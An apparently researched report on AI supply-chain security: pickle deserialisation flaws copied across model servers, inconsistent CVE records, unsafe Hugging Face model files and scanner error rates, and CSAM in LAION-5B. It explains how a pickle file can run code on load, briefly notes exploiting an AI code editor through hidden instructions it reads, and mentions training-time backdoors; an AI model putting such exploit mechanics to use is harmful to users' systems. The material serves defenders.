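Oligo Security first found the flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its models. According to Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*, Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September 2024, and on 10 October Meta released a corrected version that replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. Oligo then looked at other projects and repeatedly found the same flaw.

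### Six programs and their records

| Program | CVE record for the flaw | Response | When a system is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in 0.0.41 | It uses Meta's own default code for running models |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unfixed and made a newer one the default | It runs the old engine and splits one model across several machines |
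| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message; versions before 0.18.2 are affected | An attacker has local access to the server |
| Max Serve (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with a safer format; versions before 25.6 are affected | Someone has switched on an experimental option |
| SGLang | None in 2025, several in 2026 | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 | Depends on which features are on |
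| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Unfixed in November 2025 | Oligo gave no conditions |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". Lumelsky also reports that Max Serve borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. For Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, Lumelsky describes nearly identical code but does not identify a copied file, and their developers may have independently chosen the same convenient function. Defenders can find copied files by searching for text from the source, but that search may miss the same flaw in code written independently.

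Even where CVE records exist, several are hard to use. GCVE (2024), a public database that republishes CVE records, lists the affected range for Llama Stack as version 0 up to `7a8aa775e5a267cf8660d83140011a0b7f91e005`. This is the identifier of a code change, but the record labels it as a version number, so a scanner cannot tell whether release 0.0.40 comes before or after it. Depending on how the scanner handles the error, it might report nothing, or read the leading 7 as a version and flag every release, including the fixed ones.

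MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025), the record for Max Serve, has "n/a" in the fields for vendor, product and version, and names the software only in the free-text description. GitHub's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025) reproduces, includes the package name, `modular`, and the corrected version, so a scanner that reads GitHub's data can match it. Both appeared on 18 November 2025. Oligo dates Modular's fix to June, so scanners had no record to match for about five months after the fix.

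NVIDIA's record, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, has a proper version range, but it describes a "data validation issue" in the program's "python executor" and mentions neither ZeroMQ nor pickle. Someone who had read about the Llama Stack flaw and searched the catalogue for similar ones would probably have overlooked it. Severity scores were also a poor guide, since CISA gave the Llama Stack flaw 6.3 out of 10 and Snyk gave it 9.8 on the same scale.

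The sources disagree about whether a fix exists for vLLM. Lumelsky lists the flaw as fixed because a newer engine without it had become the default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, the maintainers "have decided not to fix this issue" because the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and a repair would have been invasive. The maintainers advised anyone still using the old engine across several machines to keep those machines on a secure network.

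Two databases then recorded this decision as different ranges of affected versions. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists every version before 0.10.0 as affected. A team on version 0.9 could therefore get a clean result from one scanner and a warning from another. GitLab's range is safer to follow. The maintainers left the code alone, so there is no obvious reason for 0.9 to be safe, and OSV's range may simply stop at the newest release that existed when the record was published. Most teams on 0.9 were probably unaffected anyway, because they used the new engine or ran the model on one machine, but they would have had to check their configuration to know.

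An outside scan of the network would not show which systems are affected. Lumelsky found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of them clearly on working model servers, but many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle and so don't have this vulnerability. A scan would also miss vLLM's flaw, which is in the secondary machines that connect out to a primary one. To exploit it, an attacker has to control the primary machine or redirect the traffic.

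### SGLang's repeated flaws

SGLang had no CVE record when Oligo published its analysis, although SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged the analysis. SGLang received CVE records in 2026, as other researchers found the same pattern in other parts of the program. In March, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, described two places where SGLang unpickled network messages without checking the sender (CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060). Orca Security wrote at the time that the maintainers had not responded and that there was no patch. CERT/CC's revised notice of 7 April lists version 0.5.10 as the fix.

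CVE-2026-7301 appeared in May and affects the part of SGLang that schedules image and video generation. No patch was available, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). CVE-2026-14890 followed in July and affects a backup component for models that span many processors. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), the maintainers had started to replace pickle throughout, but the setting that turns it on was still the default.

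A team that upgraded to 0.5.10 in April and considered the issue resolved would have had to reopen it twice by the end of July. TensorRT-LLM had a milder version of this problem. In May 2026, another record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026), reported unsafe unpacking of data in a different part of NVIDIA's program.

### Why a dependency scanner finds nothing

Suppose an organisation runs SGLang and reads the May 2025 advisory for vLLM. Its scanner correctly reports that vLLM isn't installed, but the organisation is still running code copied from vLLM. Copying a file doesn't add an entry to the list of dependencies, so the list doesn't connect the two projects. The organisation therefore answers "no" to the second question of an exposure check, whether the component is in the inventory, and ends the check too early.

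The programs do share one dependency, pyzmq. Searching the inventory for it would have produced a short list of programs to examine, but no advisory recommended that search. The maintainer of pyzmq agreed with Oligo that unpickling untrusted data is unsafe, but held that running the function on an open connection "isn't a choice pyzmq makes". The maintainer had a point, because an advisory against pyzmq itself would have flagged every program that uses the library, including those that never call `recv_pyobj`. The project did add warnings to its documentation and change its examples.

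*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens outside AI. The researchers sampled one in a thousand code changes from an archive that covers most public open-source projects, and found 690,500 cases where a newly added file already existed elsewhere. Only 4.25% had a recorded origin that a later maintainer could follow, and 1.97% also recorded a version. Nearly three in ten of the 690,500 cases were not really copying, for example when two projects ran the same tool and got the same output. Excluding these and a few unclassifiable cases raises the share with a recorded origin to about 5.5%. SGLang's developers did better than most, because the note at the top of their file names the source project, though not the version they took. SBOM authors who want to list copied code, as the 2026 standard allows, will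 usually have no such note.

He and colleagues also searched the whole archive for copies of files with known vulnerabilities and found 17,314 code changes that had introduced one. In 88% of them, a project had copied someone else's entire library into its own source code. The median gap between the original project's fix and a later edit to the copy was 640 days in cases where the researchers could see both. Some of those edits may have been unrelated to the flaw, so the true delay could be longer. PointCloudLibrary, which processes 3D scans, contained vulnerable code from the compression library zlib for nearly nine years.

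### What similarity search can and cannot find

Without a dependency record, a defender can compare the code itself. The simplest method, which He and colleagues used to find their copies, is to hash each file and look up the hash in a table of vulnerable files. This is fast and gives almost no false matches, but it finds only identical files, so it would probably have missed SGLang's "adapted" copy.

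Clone detectors look for code that is similar but not necessarily identical, and they can handle only some edits. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a vulnerable function in radare2, a tool for analysing programs. Somebody had renamed the function and its variables and changed the formatting, and existing detectors missed the flaw, which was still there. VulCoCo first converts each function to a list of numbers, so that functions with similar code get similar numbers, and then uses a language model to check whether the closest matches still contain the flaw. By June 2025, open-source maintainers had accepted 75 fixes that its developers submitted.

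Neither method is much use when a second team has made the same mistake in different code. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, studied 688 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and 251 published flaws, and found the same kinds of mistake recurring across projects that do similar work. For example, in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for training models, a file location typed by a user goes straight to a function that loads the file unsafely. In ms-swift, another training tool, the program puts the location into a text command and runs that command as a separate process, which loads the file. The danger is the same, but a tool that traces calls from one function to the next can't follow the location past the text command.

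Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a system that uses language models to do this kind of search. It starts with a known flaw and identifies where the attacker's input enters, which operation that input reaches and what check is missing. It then looks for parts of other projects that do the same job and, where possible, tries a working attack in an isolated environment. The team tested it with eight known flaws on 20 projects.

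| Method | Real flaws found | False alarms | Real flaws missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 |
| Claude Code (a general coding agent) | 25 | 39 | 44 |
| Vulnhalla (fixed search rules, filtered by a language model) | 10 | 16 | 59 |

Every method missed well over half of the 69 real flaws, and these figures exclude flaws outside the pool of candidates. An empty result from any of them would therefore have been weak evidence that a project was safe. The misses were due in large part to limited budgets. In the project with the most misses, InfraScope had stopped after three rounds. When the researchers let it continue, it reported the relevant flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. The evaluation used DeepSeek-V3.2, and current models are considerably stronger, so a repeat today should find more. Attackers can run the same search too, and a defender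 needs the source code to run it.

Several of InfraScope's false alarms came from software where the risky behaviour was the purpose of the feature, such as a notebook that runs whatever code its user types. The system could show that the code ran, but it couldn't determine whether the person who sent it should have been allowed to run it. Experts also disagree about such cases, and their disagreements affect whether an advisory reaches the people who need it.

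### Ray and the disputed record

Ray, maintained by the company Anyscale, is a framework for spreading Python and AI workloads over many machines. Its job interface runs code that users submit, and for years it had no login. Researchers reported the missing login in 2023, and it received the number CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale disputed that it was a flaw, since the interface is meant to run submitted code and Ray's documentation told users to keep it inside a strictly controlled network.

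The CVE catalogue kept the record but labelled it "disputed" and added Anyscale's objection to the description. Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that many scanners left the disputed record out of their results, so teams with open Ray servers got no warning. By then, Oligo had found a campaign, which it named ShadowRay, in which attackers had been breaking into such servers since September 2023, stealing credentials and using the processors to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025, it described a second campaign, in which compromised Ray servers attacked others automatically, and reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet.

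Showing the record would have helped, but checking version numbers would still have been the wrong test. The record's description names versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, which the researchers had examined, but the behaviour was part of Ray's design. A scanner that matched only those two versions would have cleared other releases that worked the same way. Teams needed to know whether outsiders could reach their servers. Anyscale seems to have accepted this much, because after the first campaign it released a tool that tests for open ports, and Ray 2.52 later added an optional login.

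The attacks show that a great many people ran Ray in a way its makers had warned against, which Anyscale could reasonably call the users' mistake. The dispute was about whose fault the exposure was, but leaving the record out of scan results also meant that users weren't told about it.

### The MCP flaw of April 2026

There was a similar argument over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI models to tools. Anthropic also publishes software kits that developers use to build MCP into their products. In one common arrangement, the product runs a command stored in its settings to start a tool on the same machine. An outsider who can change those settings can choose which command runs.

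OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical flaw in the kits themselves, present in every supported programming language. The company ran commands on six live production platforms and sent more than 30 reports to individual projects. It argues that Anthropic could protect everyone at once by having the kits accept only approved commands. Anthropic declined and, according to OX, called the behaviour expected and a secure default, and said developers are responsible for checking the input.

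OX is right that one change in the kits would reach far more products than dozens of separate repairs. The number of products with the same mistake also suggests that the kits make it easy to make. But a function for starting programs has to start programs, and the kit cannot distinguish settings that came from a trusted administrator from those that came from a stranger. OX overstates its case in claiming that any developer who builds on the kits inherits the exposure. Its own advice to developers treats the danger as arising when user input reaches the command settings, which can't happen in a product with fixed settings.

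Unlike in the ShadowMQ case, the dependency link exists here. An SBOM can list the MCP kit, so a company can find every product that contains it. However, the CVE numbers OX lists are for individual products, so a scanner that finds the kit can't match it to any of them. Each product needs its own assessment, and the results vary a lot. An attacker needs a login to exploit LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), but can exploit Windsurf, an AI code editor, through hidden instructions in material the editor reads, with no action by the user. Upsonic, a framework for AI agents, already restricted which commands could run, but OX got around this by passing extra arguments to a permitted command.

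OX lists ten products in its table and marks three as patched, including LiteLLM. The table gives no version numbers, so LiteLLM users can't tell from it whether their installed copy has the fix. OX also lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, but marks one as patched and the other only as reported. This is probably a mistake, but anyone who searches by that number could read the wrong product's status. OX also describes Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI as vulnerable, but none of them appears in the table with a CVE number.

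The maintainers of vLLM also declined to change their code, but they published a CVE record identifying the engine and the arrangement of machines that create the risk. Users can tell from the record whether they are exposed, even if nobody has settled whether the behaviour is a vulnerability.

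## Unsafe model files on Hugging Face and the software that uses them

ShadowMQ was dangerous because model servers unpickled messages from anyone who could reach them. Many AI models are pickle files, and developers routinely download them from people they don't know. The largest public source is Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. It hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Hugging Face scans uploads and labels files that look dangerous. A defender who learns of such a label has to work out whether any of their software loads the labeled model or another model made from it.

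### How loading a model can run code

A model's weights are only numbers, so a file that stores them does not need the instructions that a pickle contains. But PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running models, uses pickle by default. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes the two most important instructions: GLOBAL, which imports a function by name from the software on the user's machine, and REDUCE, which calls that function with arguments from the file.

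In an ordinary model file, these instructions rebuild the arrays of weights. An attacker can instead write instructions that import Python's `exec` function, which runs text as a program, and pass it a program stored in the file. Python runs that program while loading the file and then returns a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

Hugging Face developed another format, SafeTensors, to store weights without this risk. A SafeTensors file starts with a short header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the numbers in those arrays. The format cannot express instructions, so the loader has none to run. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls the design "intentionally simple".

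SafeTensors protects only the loading of the weights. It doesn't protect against a backdoor learned in training, because that backdoor is in the weights themselves. A model's repository (the folder of files its uploader publishes) can also include Python code, which the popular Transformers library will run if the developer loading the model sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

Pickle is becoming less common among new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that had more than 1,000 downloads a month and were created in the year to June 2026. Older models are still in heavy use, though, and *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of the popular models it studied existed only as pickle. It also found that developers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the pickle copy beside it, so a user's exposure depends on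 which copy their software loads.

### What a warning on Hugging Face means

Hugging Face runs an antivirus program and an import scan on every upload. The import scan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof". Hugging Face also shows results from outside scanners, and added Protect AI's in October 2024, JFrog's in March 2025 and VirusTotal (2025) in October of that year.

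According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners gives a file. A threat that only one scanner recognises therefore still produces a warning, but so does a false alarm from any scanner. When the researchers tested malicious files in Skops, a format none of the scanners supported, Hugging Face labelled them "Safe". A defender who trusted that label would stop checking too early.

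Protect AI publishes its findings in a database called Insights DB, which Palo Alto Networks now operates. A typical entry, Palo Alto Networks' *jameslahm / yoloe*, gives the date of the scan, the rating "Unsafe" and a code, PAIT-PYTCH-100, which means that a PyTorch model can run arbitrary code when it loads. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that the company treats such code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. An "Unsafe" rating therefore does not by itself mean that somebody planted malware.

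A rating also applies only to the version the scanner examined. Protect AI's *cybersectony / phishing-email-detection-distilbert_v2.4.1* lists seven versions of one model's repository and marks five of them "Never scanned", including the one in which the uploader added the model. A team that pinned one of those five would have no scan result for it.

### Following 16,977 flagged models

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) traced flagged models into the software that uses them. It started with the 16,977 models in a January 2026 copy of Insights DB. Protect AI had counted 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious findings by April 2025, so the paper probably left out those that were only suspicious, though it doesn't say so.

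| Where they looked | How they searched | Flagged models found | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public code on GitHub | Exact model name | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Packages on GitHub | Packages from repositories that name a flagged model | 68 | 185 packages |
| Derivative models on Hugging Face | The `base_model` tag that an uploader can fill in | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face, called Spaces | Model name in the application's code | 657 | 1,239 applications |

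Nguyen and colleagues call their figures a probable lower bound. Code search covers only public code, and it misses copies of the model under other names and programs that assemble the model's name while they run. But the figures overstate the danger in one respect, because a program can mention a model without loading it.

The most referenced model, `tiny-random-OnnxStableDiffusionPipeline`, appears 976 times in 350 repositories. Hugging Face made this tiny model with random weights for automated tests, so few of those references are likely to be in software that serves customers.

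A later part of the study gives a better idea of scale. The researchers kept only Python files that were not tests, which left 1,156 files in 817 of the 5,040 repositories, or about one in six. Some of the other repositories may use the models seriously in another language or in notebooks, but many presumably mention them only in tests, lists or documentation.

The package count is the weakest of the four because it includes every package from a repository that names a flagged model, whether or not the package contains or loads that model. Most of the 185 packages are container images. A defender who found one on the list would have to open the image to learn whether it contains or loads the model.

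### The example of lxyuan/distilbert-student

Nguyen and colleagues use one model to show how far a flagged file can spread. The model, whose name they shorten to lxyuan/distilbert-student, classifies text in several languages as positive, neutral or negative. Insights DB flags it with the same code, PAIT-PYTCH-100. The researchers found it in 82 Spaces and 449 GitHub repositories, which is more repositories than they found for the test model. It also had 24 declared derivatives.

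The study reports 655,000 accumulated downloads for the model. This is probably a monthly figure, because a December 2024 copy of the model's Hugging Face page, *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, shows almost 1.9 million downloads in the previous month. The same copy lists 15 fine-tuned models (versions trained further) and 52 Spaces. Both numbers had grown by more than half by the time of the study, so people were still adopting the model after Protect AI had begun scanning the site.

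A defender who starts from the warning can follow some of these links easily and others only with a lot of work.

| Link | Where to find it | Available from the model's page? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning to model | Insights DB and the label on Hugging Face | Yes |
| Model to declared derivatives | The "model tree" | Yes |
| Model to Spaces | A list of Spaces that use it | Yes |
| Model to public code | A GitHub search for the full name | No |
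| Public code to packages | The package list of each repository | No |
| Model to undeclared derivatives and renamed copies | No index exists | No |
| Model to a company's private code | The company's own search | No |

Some models are copied under new names. Clarifai's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments* is, according to its description, the same model as `lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student`, but its name omits "lxyuan" and "student". Spark NLP's *Multilingual distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline* (2025) credits its model to Lyubka, and its name suggests a copy or close derivative of lxyuan's model. An exact search for the original name would find neither listing by its title. Either company may have removed the danger by converting the weights to another format, but the defender would have to find the copy before checking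 that.

Most organisations would instead start with a product that uses some model. They would read the `base_model` tag on the model's page, look up that base model in Insights DB, and repeat the process for the base model's own base. They would then check which file their software loads. Users of derived models receive no notice about a problem in the base model, so a team using one of the 24 derivatives would have no particular reason to start checking.

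Even a complete chain doesn't show that a derivative is dangerous. Of the 24, only four had moved to SafeTensors, and the rest used the older `.bin` files, which normally contain pickle. Most had not been scanned, and several of the scanned ones triggered warnings about their imports. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability may have spread. That is possible, but a developer who fine-tunes a model loads the original file, trains the weights and saves a new file. An attacker's instruction in the original file runs during loading and normally isn't saved in the new one, though it can persist if it is part of the model's own structure. The original file itself is therefore a greater risk to the developer's computer than to the derivative's users.

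The study's wider numbers fit this explanation. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a base model, only 57 had a base that was also flagged. Whatever triggered the flag usually seems to have entered with the derivative, although some base models may never have been scanned properly.

The original model may also be less dangerous than the flag implies. By December 2024 its page listed SafeTensors weights. Recent versions of Transformers load the SafeTensors copy by default when a repository has one, so a program using one of those versions would probably never open the pickle file.

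One of the 449 repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. The model's name appears in the code for its Hugging Face plugin, and the project publishes container images built from the same code. Plugins of this kind usually send text to Hugging Face's servers and get an answer back. If this one does, the images contain the model's name, but the model file never reaches the customer's machine.

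### How developers load the models

Nguyen and colleagues examined how the code in the 1,156 Python files used the model's name. They replaced every flagged name with the marker `UNSAFE_MODEL_NAME` and converted each file into a graph of the program's structure and data flow. They then used another program to search the graphs for the most common patterns that included the marker. It found 809 patterns, and removing those that were part of a larger one left 195.

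They sorted the results into four groups:

- The developer passes the name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model.
- The developer stores the name in a variable first and passes the variable on.
- The name goes through a function that the developer wrote, so it no longer appears where the model loads.
- An `if` statement decides whether to download or load the model.

In the patterns the researchers found, the `if` statement decided practical matters such as whether a copy of the file was already on the disk. None of the patterns compared the file's hash with a known good value or tested in any other way where the model came from.

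This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The search kept only the 50 most common patterns for each framework, so a check written by a few careful teams would not have shown up. The researchers also simplified the graphs by removing most text values. The easiest precaution on Hugging Face is to pin a model to an exact version by its commit identifier, but the analysis would probably have missed this because developers usually write the identifier as a text value. The general finding is still believable, because none of the common loading functions requires a check and the sample code on model pages rarely includes one.

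The researchers then checked whether the code loaded each model in a way that could trigger its flaw. They identified 554 relevant places in the code and judged 553 vulnerable. In 533 of these, the flaw was code that runs while the model loads. Of those 533, 272 used functions that the researchers class as having no safeguard, and 261 used functions whose safeguard the developer had left out or turned off. The other 20 involved code that runs while the model is in use. The researchers also counted 48 places where the developer had set `trust_remote_code=True`.

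Code that leaves out a safeguard may still be safe if the default is safe. PyTorch's `torch.load` function has a restricted mode, `weights_only`, that permits only a short list of harmless functions. This mode has been the default since PyTorch 2.6, according to a user's bug report on Hugging Face. Code that omits the setting is therefore dangerous with version 2.5 but fairly safe with 2.6. The study counts it as vulnerable in both cases. It also counts Transformers code as vulnerable if it doesn't require SafeTensors, even though the library may use SafeTensors anyway.

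The restricted mode has also had flaws. OSV's *PyTorch* documents one that let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only` switched on. Intruder describes another that could corrupt memory and possibly run code, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0. A defender therefore needs to know which file the program loads, with which settings and library version. An ordinary software inventory records only the library version.

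### How often the scanners are wrong

The study depends entirely on the scanner's flags, and recent tests suggest that many flags on Hugging Face are false alarms. Qin and colleagues collected 959 harmless pickle-based models and 92 malicious ones, and tested three existing scanners and their own scanner, DITTO, on them.

| Scanner | Could not scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
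| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 1.7% | 28.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan, the open-source scanner related to Insights DB | 20.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Fickling | 1.1% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read, which makes some scanners look more effective than they were. ModelScan missed seven of the 92 malicious files and, judging by the percentages, could not read another nine, so it flagged 76. PickleScan's score of 0% excludes seven malicious files that researchers had packaged so that PyTorch could open them but the scanners could not.

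False alarms matter even more because malicious files are rare. Suppose one pickle file in 1,000 were malicious. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate, a team that scanned 1,000 files would get about 287 false alarms and at most one real one, so it would soon stop reading the alerts.

Qin and colleagues also inspected all 21 files in their sample of popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found that every one was harmless. JFrog (2025) had found in March 2025 that more than 96% of the "unsafe" labels from pickle scanning were false alarms. JFrog sells a rival scanner and had an interest in that result, but Qin and colleagues reached a similar one independently.

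Many of the false alarms come from one Python function, `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to fetch the function that runs system commands. YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images, uses `getattr` to fetch a routine called `forward` that every such model needs. A scanner that looks only for the name `getattr` can't distinguish these uses.

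Ultralytics/YOLO11 has the most derivatives of any flagged model, with 100 of the 419. Qin and colleagues examined it and judged it harmless because it uses `getattr` only to fetch `forward`. If Insights DB flagged it for that use of `getattr`, almost a quarter of the derivatives in the study come from a model that was flagged by mistake.

Scanners also miss real threats. JFrog describes a model called zpbrent/transfo-xl that Hugging Face had marked as safe. The file contained no obviously harmful instruction, but loading it caused the Transformers library to download and load a second model that contained one. Attackers also use the site. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* covers two malicious PyTorch models that the security company ReversingLabs found there.

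DITTO does better because it follows what a file does with each function and then uses a language model to judge whether that behaviour is normal. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most of the missed files were demonstrations that ran a harmless command. DITTO's developers also built the test set, so its accuracy on other files may be lower.

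Another approach is to watch what a model does as it runs. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) tested one such tool, ModelShield, on 252 harmless files and 84 that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. ModelShield raised no false alarms but reported only 47 of the 84. One of the 37 files it did not report turned out to be harmless, which shows that the samples researchers use to measure scanners can be mislabelled. Qin and colleagues had removed what appears to be the same file from their own set after running it in isolation.

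### Models with no declared parent

The count of 419 derivatives includes only models whose uploaders filled in the `base_model` tag. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, or 29.6%. Uploaders named a training dataset for only 7.1%.

Some of the remaining 70% have no parent model to declare, since some developers train a model from scratch and others upload tests or abandoned experiments. Nobody knows how many of the models are derivatives. If half of all the models were, about two in five derivatives would lack the tag, and that proportion would be higher if derivatives made up more than half.

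Training software often writes the tag automatically. Hugging Face's *distilbert-new2* page names lxyuan's model as the base, and a label shows that training software generated the page. The software recorded the base model and the test scores, but listed the training data as "an unknown dataset". The page has only "More information needed" under the headings for the model's description and intended uses. A model may have no tag if its developer trains it with other software or renames the files before uploading them.

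Other fields are also incomplete. For more than half of models, developers don't state how they made the model from its parent, for instance by fine-tuning or compression, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that a third of models had no model card, the documentation page that might otherwise describe the parent.

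In a survey by *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36% of model publishers and 22% of users named missing links from a model to its parents as a barrier to tracing its lineage. The researchers concluded that people rarely trace lineage because the documentation is incomplete, not because they lack interest. Statistical tests can sometimes show that one model descends from another, but a defender has to suspect a particular parent before running such a test.

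### A vulnerability record for models

Nguyen and colleagues want machine-readable vulnerability records for models, like those for ordinary software. Dependency scanners such as pip-audit check Python packages against such records, but no equivalent tool checks a project's models against Insights DB. The researchers also want the records to show how models are related, so that hubs and security tools can pass a warning on to derivatives, packages and applications.

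The naming problem is partly solved. A package URL of the form `pkg:huggingface/owner/model@commit` identifies an exact version of a Hugging Face model, and Insights DB has findings for many models. But the code PAIT-PYTCH-100, unlike a CVE number, refers to a type of threat rather than a particular flaw, and both jameslahm/yoloe and lxyuan's model have it.

Passing warnings on to derivatives automatically is harder to justify. If YOLO11's flag is a false alarm, this would produce 101 false alarms instead of one. Even if the warning is correct, a derivative may be safe, because code in a pickle file often disappears when somebody fine-tunes the model and saves it again. For threats of this kind, it would be more useful to attach the record to the dangerous file's hash. A team could then check its own copies, whatever their names, and ignore derivatives with different files until someone had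 scanned them. Lineage is more useful for tracing threats in the weights themselves, because further training may not remove them.

A record would also need to specify which ways of loading the file expose a program to the flaw. For lxyuan's model, it might list the pickle file as affected and the SafeTensors copy as unaffected. VEX statements provide this kind of information for ordinary software. It is unclear who would write the record for a model, since many models come from individuals with no security team and no obligation to respond.

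Nguyen and colleagues also propose showing warnings when a program downloads a model. Many AI frameworks fetch files from Hugging Face through the same few functions, such as `hf_hub_download`, so a check in those functions would cover a lot of software at once. It would work for private code, which outsiders cannot search, and would not require anyone to have kept an inventory. It would miss models that a company had already copied to its own servers. The labels would also have to become more accurate first, because with current scanners the warnings would interrupt many people loading harmless models.

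## Tainted training data and the models built on it

When someone discovers harmful material in a training dataset, defenders need to know which models were trained on it, and the developers may never have disclosed that. Defenders can find and delete a model file that a scanner flags, but with tainted data they may have nothing to delete, because the data is not a separate part of the finished model.

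The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images, with captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled it from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Developers used it to train image generators, including the popular Stable Diffusion models, which used parts of it.

### The discovery in LAION-5B

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the linked images included child sexual abuse material. Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. The search used hashes of known illegal images, some of which also match altered copies, and classifiers to detect previously unlisted images. It found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The confirmed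 instances amount to about one link in 5.8 million.

Accounts differ on which models Thiel wanted withdrawn. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) applies the recommendation, "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", to image generators trained on LAION-5B. A Forbes article in the AI Incident Database limits it to models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards. The narrower version is probably right, because Thiel also gave advice on altering existing models and on hosting models trained on the dataset, which he would have had little reason to do if he wanted them all withdrawn. Following either version would require someone to identify which models had used the data.

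### Why nobody could list the models

Anyone could take LAION's list, fetch the images from the original websites and keep a private copy. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts the data. LAION posted a notice on its website urging everyone who used the dataset to delete it or remove the suspect material, which suggests it had no list of users to contact.

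Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) pointed out that many model developers did not have clear records of their training data or did not share them. Google had confirmed that it used LAION data for the first version of Imagen, its image generator, but outsiders had to guess which other models used it.

A developer's admission that it used LAION-5B would not have settled whether its model had learned from the illegal images, because developers using the dataset could have trained on different images. A developer might have used only part of the dataset, as with Stable Diffusion. The date of the download also matters, because links stop working when websites remove images. LAION later matched 2,236 links to suspected material and thinks about 1,228 of them were already dead when Thiel checked them. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 could have received some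 that were gone by the end of 2023.

A developer who had never used LAION-5B could also have been affected. The dataset's links came from Common Crawl, which anyone can use, so another team building a dataset from the same archive could have collected the same images.

### What LAION and others withdrew

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023. According to LAION (2024), it learned of the findings from journalists only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Researchers who find a software flaw normally warn its maintainers before publishing, as Alibaba's engineer did with Log4j.

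Nobody could publish a list of these links, the way an advisory for a software flaw can list the affected versions, because it would have led people to illegal material. LAION instead obtained 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. It compared them with hashes it had already computed for its own dataset, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. The comparison found 2,236 matches, including all 1,008 confirmed instances.

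LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to material those organisations knew about. That is a little too confident, because LAION compared exact hashes, which change when somebody resizes or re-saves an image, so it could have missed altered copies.

On 30 August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. A team that still has the old dataset can compare the two and delete every entry missing from the new one. LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters rated as probably unsafe, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few thousand links matched the hash lists of illegal images.

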